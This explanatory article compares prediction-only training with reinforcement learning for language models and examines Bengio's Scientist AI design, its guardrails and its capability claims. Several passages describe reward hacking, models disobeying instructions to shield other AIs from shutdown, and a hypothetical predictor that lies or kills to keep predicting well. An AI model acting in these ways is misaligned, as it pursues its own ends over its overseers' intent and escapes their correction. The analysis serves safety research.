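# Can AI trained only to predict match the reasoning and long-task skill that reinforcement learning produces?

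## What do prediction training and reward training each do to a language model?

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train the strongest language models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict existing text, which produces a base model. In the second, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This second stage usually produces a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought (intermediate text that leads to an answer) before it answers.

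The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero propose dropping the reward stage to make AI safer, an approach they call Scientist AI. They hold that this can be done with little or no loss of capability, including in mathematics, programming and tasks that take a skilled person hours or days. To judge that claim, we need some idea of what each kind of training changes in a model.

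### Learning to predict recorded text

Prediction training needs only a large collection of text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then looks up the token that came next and applies a penalty called the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

Suppose the passage is "The capital of Australia is" and the next word is "Canberra". A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss would be about 3.00 at a probability of 0.05 and zero at a probability of 1. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over all the text.

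Overconfidence raises a model's average loss under this rule. Suppose the next word in some context is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is 4.6 whenever the next word is "no". A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

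Matching the training data both helps and hurts a model's reasoning. If a third of the worked solutions in the data go wrong at a certain step, the best predictor will also go wrong there a third of the time when generating solutions, unless earlier text suggests the writer is reliable. Log loss doesn't distinguish true text from false text. It also doesn't weight tokens by importance, so in a thousand-token solution, a minus sign that determines the answer counts no more than any other token.

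A base model can still write a chain of thought, because its training text contains many worked solutions it can imitate. A few examples in the prompt, or the words "Let's think step by step", are often enough to make it write one.

### Learning from scored attempts

Outcome-based reinforcement learning starts with a problem and a verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether an attempt is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the verifier returns a score of 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and training raises the average score over all the problems. The verifier can compare the final answer with a known solution in mathematics, or run a set of tests on code.

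In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, the model makes several attempts at one problem, for example eight. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the eight chains of thought differ. The verifier then checks the final answers. If two are right and six are wrong, the average score is 0.25.

Next the program calculates each attempt's "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (here 0.43). Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The program then changes the parameters to make the two right attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, by an amount that depends on each attempt's advantage.

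The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows where the method gets its signal.

| Right answers among eight | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A lone success on a hard problem is strongly reinforced, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The method therefore depends on the model it starts from. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of sixteen will contain a success only about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the figure drops below 2%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run this method with far more attempts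 per problem than older methods, since an attempt's value depends entirely on the others in its group.

The step that raises an attempt's probability closely resembles prediction training, since both make a particular string of tokens more probable. Prediction training takes the string from the training data and always pushes its probability up. In reward training, the model writes the string itself, and the advantage sets the size of the update, which pushes the string's probability down if the advantage is negative.

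Researchers call training "on-policy" when the model learns from its own attempts rather than from someone else's record. This lets it practise on the situations that its own habits lead to, including its own mistakes. In practice, generating attempts is slow, so developers use one large batch for several updates, and by the last update the model differs slightly from the version that wrote the attempts. Developers limit this mismatch with clipping, which removes the incentive to push an attempt's probability far beyond what it was when the model wrote it, and with a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

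The reward signal is also coarse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for right-or-wrong scores in which every token of an attempt has the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore gets the same upward push as the step that solved the problem, and a good idea in a failed attempt gets pushed down with the rest. Useful steps separate from useless ones only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones. Prediction training, by contrast, provides a separate correction at every token.

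### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers grade both kinds of model by how often their attempts succeed. Pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, pass@16 is 56% and pass@128 is above 99%.

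In the earlier group of eight attempts, two were right, so pass@1 is 25%. Of the 28 possible pairs of those attempts, 13 contain at least one right answer, so the estimated pass@2 is about 46%.

Two models with the same pass@1 over a set of problems can differ in pass@k. If one model solves every problem on a quarter of its attempts, and another always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 25%. With more attempts, the first model's score approaches 100%, while the second's stays at 25%. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k at large k to gauge which problems a model can solve at all.

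A model with high pass@k isn't necessarily useful, because someone still has to pick out the right attempt. In mathematics, pass@k can also overstate a model's ability, since a faulty argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for 25 of the hardest problems their base model solved on one school-level test, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are less of a worry in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes a whole suite of tests.

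### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), is the best-known case of a base model going straight into reward training. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual intermediate stage in which a model imitates human-written solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model might try.

The reward had two parts. One depended on whether the answer was right, which a program checked against the known solution in mathematics or by running test cases for code. The other depended on whether the model had put its working and its answer inside the required tags. Neither part assessed the quality of the reasoning. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

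A model trained only to predict had a pass@1 of 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. After further training, its pass@1 rose to 77.9%, and its accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several attempts and took the most common answer.

The model's answers also grew much longer over the run. It began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, though the reward stage included no examples of this. Part of the accuracy gain was a jump at update 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens.

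Some of the rise from 15.6% may reflect a model learning to finish its answers properly rather than learning mathematics. In their own tests, Yue and colleagues found that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples, and a verifier gives no credit for an answer it cannot find. The experiment shows that reward training greatly improved single-attempt accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the underlying skill the base model already had.

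R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company alternated reward training with stages of imitation to make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1. R1 is the better assistant as a result, but R1-Zero gives clearer evidence of what reward training does on its own.

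### The worry about rewards, and how far they have taken models

Reward training works well, but it strengthens whatever scored highly, and a score is only a stand-in for what the developer wanted. If a flawed test suite accepts a program that cheats, cheating becomes more probable, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI kept learned scoring models out of R1-Zero's training because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and it confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 updates of R1's final stage for a similar reason. A deeper worry is that a model with millions of rounds of practice at reaching outcomes might acquire a general tendency to pursue outcomes, including some that nobody chose. Developers cannot tell from a high score whether a model aims at the task or at the score. The evidence for exploitation is much firmer than the evidence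 for unintended goals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's newest frontier model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. That is one user's judgement, and it is consistent with either worry. Training a model to predict a fixed record leaves less room for exploitation, because nothing the model outputs during training can change the text that determines its loss.

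Some language models are now very good at reasoning and long tasks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with an internal version of the company's model Claude, which by his account often "outpaced" him, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though their certificate doesn't cover how much of the proof was Claude's work. In coding, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the software-engineering benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 62.3% for the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's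 own figures, reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 also leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with a score of 65, as PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Scores are much lower on GDPx, a harder benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and software engineering. A week before Fable 5.2 came out, Kan, Megalaa and Patel reported in *GDPx* (2026) that the best model tested scored just 12%.

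No frontier model of 2026 is known to have been trained by prediction alone. Companies disclose little about their methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has more than seventy pages, and about one covers data and training. Without a prediction-only frontier model for comparison, the evidence has to come from smaller research models and from cases such as R1-Zero, where the developer has published results from both before and after reward training.

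## What do the proponents of prediction-only AI propose, and what do they claim it can do?

Scientist AI is so far a design with a mathematical argument behind it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name three ingredients that make an AI a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and "affordances", the ways a system can act on the world. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to eliminate the goals, and limits the system's actions to giving the probability that an answer is right. They want it to help scientists, to check the actions that other AI agents propose, and eventually to help build more capable AI safely.

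Bengio's proposal changes ordinary text prediction as well as the reward stage, because he thinks a model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he points to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to attribute to reward training, since protecting another AI doesn't obviously help a model score well. It is, however, something a human might do.

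The 2025 design had a "world model" that generated theories to explain the data and an "inference machine" that used those theories to answer questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reorganise this design around a single neural network, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The full safety argument applies only if developers train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model.

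### One claim, from source to decision

Suppose a company announces that its product is safe. A base model trained on the announcement becomes slightly more likely to write similar text. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use this example to show how Scientist AI would treat the same announcement.

A conversion program first turns the announcement into a record that the company stated, on a particular date, that its product is safe. That record is true even if the product is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call such records communication acts, and most of the training data would take this form. They reserve a separate, factual form for direct measurements, program outputs, proven theorems, and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. They describe what the conversion must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

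The statement "the product is safe" then becomes a latent variable, which no record shows directly and the Predictor has to infer. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Other explanations might be that the company never tested the product, or that it would lose a contract if it admitted a fault.

The Predictor's target is the posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from prior beliefs once Bayes' rule has taken the evidence into account. Suppose 80% of products of this kind are safe. Companies with a safe product announce that it's safe 95% of the time, and companies with an unsafe one do so 60% of the time. After the announcement, the probability that the product is safe is

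(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

Suppose an independent laboratory reports a fault, as it does for 5% of safe products and 70% of unsafe ones. The probability that the product is safe falls to about 0.31. A neural network can't do this calculation over everything anyone has ever written, so training instead pushes the Predictor towards the answers the full calculation would give.

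For harder questions, a second trained component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. For example, a mathematical conjecture might be likely to hold if a certain lemma is true. If the Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 0.9, and gives the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.2 if it's false, the conjecture's overall probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. With many intermediate statements, there are too many combinations to add up, so the system averages over a sample of them.

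The Explainer's output serves the same purpose as a chain of thought in a reasoning model. During training, the Explainer also gives the Predictor practice at judging what is true in psychology and politics. The Predictor would otherwise get little, because nearly all the records in those fields are communication acts.

Finally, ordinary program code called a scaffold queries the Predictor and decides what to do with the answer. In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a patch for a software flaw. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

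Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor a guardrail when it does this kind of checking. It compares the chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if the system gives no answer. They measure the difference in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

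### Consequence invariance

The design's central rule, called consequence invariance, is that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, once people use them. Bengio compares a Predictor trained this way to a climate model, whose forecasts don't depend on what anyone will do with them.

The rule forbids reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the effects of its outputs on the world. It also forbids less obvious kinds of selection, such as releasing several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best, because a version could score well by making the world easier to predict. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gives the extreme example of an AI that wanted to predict well forever. It might lie to people to get more computing power, or might kill everyone because an empty world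 is easy to predict.

The rule allows developers to train the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. They may also add the observed results of its past answers to the data for a later training run, provided those results are included as ordinary records. Whether the rule allows scoring a model's attempts at mathematics problems depends on where one draws the line between prediction and reinforcement learning.

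Bengio and colleagues also state the rule formally, as a symmetry. If two future outcomes are equally likely under the prior and past evidence doesn't distinguish them, swapping their labels should not change how neutral training proceeds, but it would change training that favoured one of them.

In their example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues say that the formal condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule still has to be worked out.

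The rule supports their main safety argument. To cause harm that is difficult to bring about, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way, so that the guardrail kept letting harmful actions through. Suppose a mental-health chatbot could do serious damage only if the guardrail made 100 errors for each of 100 users, and that one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

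Real errors are not independent, and the proponents offer the number only as an illustration. Their theorem says that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with a similar training loss. The second is how much training can increase that share. They expect the increase to be small because of consequence invariance, but nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

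### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that ignores its own influence can make worse predictions. Suppose a traffic service expects an 80% chance of a jam on a bridge, and every driver sees its forecast. Some drivers will choose another route, and the chance of a jam will fall. If publishing a forecast of q lowers the chance to 0.8 − 0.5q, then publishing 80% lowers it to 40%.

The 2025 design was open to this objection. To keep forecasts from being used to influence events, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the AI could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no effect. In the traffic example, it would answer 80%, which is correct for that imagined world but wrong if drivers read the forecast.

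In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues improve on this by treating the published forecast as an intervened variable, meaning a quantity that the model treats as if someone had set it by hand. Besides the probability of a jam, the Predictor can estimate what that probability would be if the service published 80%, or any other number. The scaffold can then look for a forecast that remains correct after publication. Here that means solving q = 0.8 − 0.5q, which gives about 53%.

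Sometimes several forecasts pass this test. For example, enough voters might follow an election forecast that whichever candidate it names wins. The scaffold then has to choose by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. In other cases no forecast passes. If all drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is above 50% and use it otherwise, every forecast will be wrong, and the scaffold can only pick one that is as close as possible.

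During training, no learning signal may pass back to the Predictor through the published forecast. The Predictor can therefore learn that a forecast of 80% would empty the bridge, but training does not favour that forecast for having this effect.

This answers the objection in principle, but the Predictor still has to learn how people react to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data, and they require that whatever governs future events also governed some past events. That requirement seems reasonable for drivers reacting to traffic reports. It's less safe to assume for a forecaster much better than any before it, because there are no past data on how people respond to one.

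The objection barely affects pure mathematics, because a theorem is true or false regardless of what the Predictor outputs. It matters much more for long tasks, because each action a system takes changes the situation it faces next.

### The claims about capability

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, given the same data and computing power, he expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model, mainly because it would reason better. A chain of thought can contain plausible nonsense that still passes the tests used in training. The Explainer's arguments, however, must break down into separate statements, like a mathematical proof. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the training objective penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

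This structure should help the system detect bad arguments, but finding good ones is a different skill. In the lemma example, the system benefits only if the Explainer proposes the right lemma, and a hard problem may need dozens of such ideas. Today's reasoning models learn to find them during reward training, so the Explainer would have to learn this another way.

He also expects Scientist AI to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because underlying mechanisms such as the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change. He says there is good evidence that models which use causal structure generalise better. This advantage is most relevant to forecasting, medicine and the natural sciences. It's less clear how much it would help with a new problem in number theory, where there are no physical causes to discover.

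Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much as today's models, because it could use the same kinds of neural network and the same optimisation methods. Only the training objective and the preparation of the data would change. Converting the training data and having the Explainer generate explanations during training would add work, however. A company that used Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would also have to pay for two large models. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said this would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed.

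Bengio claims that developers don't need reinforcement learning at all. He once showed reinforcement learning specialists a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." He considers Scientist AI's training closer to ordinary text prediction, which he says already works better than reinforcement learning.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues make a weaker case. They claim that a well-trained Predictor would keep all of a language model's basic ability to predict text, and they describe how to recover that ability. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", one can query the Predictor for the probability that the continuation begins with "Canberra". Doing this for every possible next token reproduces a language model's output. They say they haven't verified the claim by experiment.

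Even if this claim is true, it means only that the Predictor matches a base model. The Predictor would still need another way to achieve the large accuracy gain that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made during reward training.

The accuracy guarantees are similarly limited, because they apply as data and computation grow without bound and assume that the Predictor approaches the posterior as training continues. Bengio and colleagues treat the size of the errors at any realistic scale as outside the paper's scope. They also say that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions about how well the network approximates its target and understands language, and they support those assumptions with informal arguments.

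Mathematics is a good example of why the gap between the ideal and the real Predictor matters. If a conjecture follows from the axioms, the ideal posterior can give it a probability of 1. A real Predictor has to use limited computation to work out that it follows, and most of what we call mathematical ability lies in doing that well. A guarantee about the limit is therefore weak evidence of how well an affordable system would do on a competition problem.

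Wiblin objected that if the approach produced more capable models, AI companies ought to be investing in it already. Bengio replied that they didn't yet understand it, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Both explanations are plausible, and the companies' lack of interest is weak evidence either way.

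### Building an agent from a predictor

Much of the commercial demand is for agents that carry out tasks, and Bengio thinks a Predictor can also be used to build these. A scaffold could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to cause harm, then choose an action based on those estimates. He says the same method could select informative experiments. He would teach the system practical skills from records of what other agents did.

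If developers train an agent of this kind separately from the guardrail, the agent might learn to find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. Bengio proposes using one neural network for both jobs. Developers would train it so that the part that chooses actions doesn't optimize strongly where the other part's estimates of harm are uncertain.

He presents this in the 80,000 Hours interview as recent work, and the 2026 paper doesn't develop it. Bengio and colleagues say that designing agents, including ones that use tools, is beyond the paper's scope. They also warn that training the Predictor on its own interactions with the world, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure that consequence invariance is meant to exclude. Developers now use roughly that kind of training to produce capable agents. The claim that Scientist AI can match those agents on long tasks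 therefore has less support than the claim about reasoning, which at least comes with a described mechanism.

### Planned tests, funding and results

Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would use the new objective and the converted data to train small models from scratch, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It would compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary open models of the same size trained on the same data. LawZero's models would be too small to compete with commercial systems, but the comparison would be fair.

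In the other, LawZero would take an existing model, preferably one that hasn't been through reinforcement learning, and continue its training with the Scientist AI objective. This would cost much less and produce a more capable system, but it would lose the mathematical guarantees. The researchers would track whether the model becomes less deceptive and remains capable as training continues.

LawZero has had trouble measuring capability. Bengio says that most of the open models his team tried lose benchmark points after a little further training on anything, and he suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after Scientist AI training could mean that the model has lost real skill, or only that it is less closely fitted to the benchmark. To tell which, the researchers will need fresh problems or a control model that gets the same amount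 of ordinary training.

The most informative experiment on reasoning and long tasks would compare three models: Scientist AI, a base model of the same size, and a copy of that base model that had also gone through reward training. Beating the base model would show that the new objective works, but researchers would need the comparison with the reward-trained copy to find out whether developers can do without rewards.

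At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio was negotiating with governments and expected the total to reach hundreds of millions of dollars soon. He thought this would pay for a proof of concept, which might persuade companies or governments to spend the billions a full-scale model would cost.

Neither of the 2026 papers reports a capability result. Bengio and colleagues list experimental validation as future work. Lu and Bengio's September paper describes how Scientist AI would fit into a larger safety system but reports no experiments.

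## Which training methods count as prediction and which as reinforcement learning?

Bengio's proposal depends on a contrast between prediction and reinforcement learning, but many training methods fall between the two. Some use reinforcement learning algorithms to make a model better at predicting recorded text. Others train a model with the ordinary log loss on solutions it wrote itself. Whether prediction alone can match today's reasoning models depends partly on which of these methods count as prediction.

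"Prediction-only" can mean two things. In the strict sense, every update raises the probability the model gives to a fixed set of recorded data, and nothing scores the model's own attempts. In the broad sense, the data may also include the model's own attempts if a checker has accepted them.

### The range of methods

Training on ordinary text is prediction-only in the strict sense, and so is training on human solutions, which applies the same log loss to worked problems. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, also qualifies if developers collect those outputs before training. Calling it prediction-only can mislead, though, because the imitated model may have gained its skill through reinforcement learning.

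Expert iteration is prediction-only in the broad sense but not the strict one. A model attempts a set of problems, a verifier selects the correct attempts, and developers train the model to imitate them, then repeat the cycle. Zelikman and colleagues introduced a well-known version, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. Their model wrote a chain of thought for each question, and they kept the ones that led to the recorded answer. When the model failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for a chain of thought leading to it. They then trained the original model on all the kept chains, with the hints removed, and used the resulting model for the next round. The hints let the model learn from questions it couldn't yet answer, whereas a model trained with rewards learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

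Other researchers treat the chain of thought as a hidden variable. A record might contain the question "What is 17 × 24?" and the answer 408, but no working. The probability of the answer is then a sum over all the chains of thought the model might have written. Suppose there are only two chains, and the model writes the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. It answers correctly with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The answer's total probability is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, and the training objective is to raise the logarithm of that total. Given the right answer, the chance that the first chain produced it is 0.54/0.58, or 93%, so most of the update goes to that chain.

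A real model has far too many possible chains to add up, so researchers work with samples. TRICE (Phan et al., 2023) keeps one successful chain in memory for each question. The model proposes a new chain, which replaces the old one if it reaches the right answer, and the model learns to imitate whichever chain is in memory. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu et al., 2024) uses generative flow networks, which train a model to produce each item with a probability proportional to its score. A chain's score is the probability that the original language model gave to the chain and the answer together. FlowRL (2025) applies a similar technique to rewards, so that the model produces many good chains in proportion to their scores instead of concentrating on the best one.

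Two methods from 2025 use reinforcement learning to improve text prediction. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, the model writes a chain of thought before predicting how a passage continues, and it gets a reward if the prediction matches the recorded text. RLP, from researchers at Nvidia, bases the reward on how much the chain raises the log probability of the next token, compared with a prediction made without it. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives about −0.69.

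Outcome-based reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, is at the far end of the range.

### Reward training as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that when reinforcement learning penalizes a model for diverging from the base model, the best possible model is a Bayesian posterior.

The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p(x) be the base model's probability of writing attempt x, q(x) the trained model's probability, r(x) the score, and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

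Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

Now define a target distribution

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(q\*(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the first expression, the terms in p(x) cancel and leave

β ln Z − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/q\*(x)).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between the trained model and the target, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best model is therefore the target itself, q\*, which has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

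Suppose a base model has four possible attempts at a problem, A to D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Only C and D are correct, so the model succeeds 20% of the time. Conditioning on success means removing A and B and rescaling the rest, which gives C a probability of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and D 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The table compares this with reward training that scores correct attempts 1 and wrong ones 0.

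| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) | D (right) | Chance of success | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 20% | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 65% | 0.47 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 99.98% | 1.61 |
| Conditioning on success | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% | 1.61 |
| Always D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 3.00 |

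At β = 0.5, the probability of each correct attempt relative to each wrong one rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. Conditioning on acceptance by a checker that accepts every correct attempt and 13.5% of wrong ones would give the same result. As β approaches zero, the share of wrong attempts the checker accepts also approaches zero, and the result approaches ordinary conditioning on correctness. C remains three times as likely as D at every value of β because they have the same score.

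Without any penalty, the objective does not depend on how the model divides its probability between C and D, so a model that always outputs D scores as well as the posterior does. If D scored even slightly higher than C, the best unpenalised model would produce only D. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

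They conclude that the method works for language models because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty makes text repetitive and less fluent, while some methods that move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning perform about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. That evidence comes mostly from tasks such as summarising text or making it less offensive, where variety matters. It's less persuasive for a competition problem, where one correct solution is enough.

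The result also describes an ideal endpoint that real training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty often differs little from stopping training early, and that the formal result probably doesn't hold for early stopping. Some recent methods for training reasoning models, such as DAPO (2025), leave the penalty out.

A real network may also be unable to represent the posterior exactly, and the methods then lead to different approximations. Reward training measures the mismatch over the model's own attempts, so a model that always writes C and never D has a mismatch of only ln(1/0.75), or 0.29. Expert iteration measures the mismatch over the accepted attempts. A quarter of those are D, so a model that gives D no probability has an infinite loss.

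### Expected success and its logarithm

A second result concerns the direction of each training step. Let s be the chance that the model solves a given problem. The derivative of ln s is the derivative of s divided by s, so

gradient of s = s × gradient of ln s.

Ordinary reward training raises the average of s. Maximum-likelihood training, such as text prediction, raises the average of a log probability. On a single problem, the gradients of s and ln s point in the same direction, but the gradient of ln s is 1/s times as large. In the example, where s is 0.2, it is five times as large.

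We can also write the gradient of ln s in terms of the individual attempts. Since s is the total probability of C and D, its gradient is 0.15 times the gradient of ln q(C) plus 0.05 times the gradient of ln q(D) at the start of training. Dividing by 0.20 gives

gradient of ln s = 0.75 × gradient of ln q(C) + 0.25 × gradient of ln q(D).

The terms on the right are the updates that prediction training would make if C and D were recorded text, and the weights are the posterior probabilities from the table. A step that increases the log probability of success therefore trains the model to imitate its own correct attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version and builds a training method, MaxRL, on it.

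Replacing s with ln s changes how much weight the hard problems get when a model trains on many problems at once. The following table shows the weight each method puts on improving a problem's success rate. GRPO is DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization.

| Current success rate | Plain reward training | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 attempts | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
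| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO falls between plain reward training and maximum likelihood on hard problems, but its weight rises again on easy ones.

MaxRL needs only a small change to the usual procedure. For each problem, plain reward training adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by the total number of attempts. MaxRL divides by the number of successful attempts. To see why this helps, write the logarithm as a series:

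ln s = −[(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …].

Keeping only the first term gives plain reward training, and keeping all the terms gives maximum likelihood. With N attempts, MaxRL follows the first N terms on average. When s is 0.2, MaxRL's weight is 2.95 with four attempts and 4.86 with sixteen, approaching 5 as attempts increase. Under plain reward training, extra attempts only reduce noise in the estimate. *RL2ML* (2026) also examines which objective a finite number of attempts gives.

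Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible because the correct label is known. Plain reward training made little progress when the starting success rate was low, while MaxRL nearly matched exact maximum likelihood when it had enough attempts per image. They then trained two base models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Across four mathematics tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. It also had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight comparisons.

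The models are small, and the method so far handles only right-or-wrong scores on single-answer tasks. The researchers list tasks with many turns as future work. Still, the results suggest that some weaknesses of reward training come from the choice of objective, and that moving the objective closer to prediction can improve reasoning.

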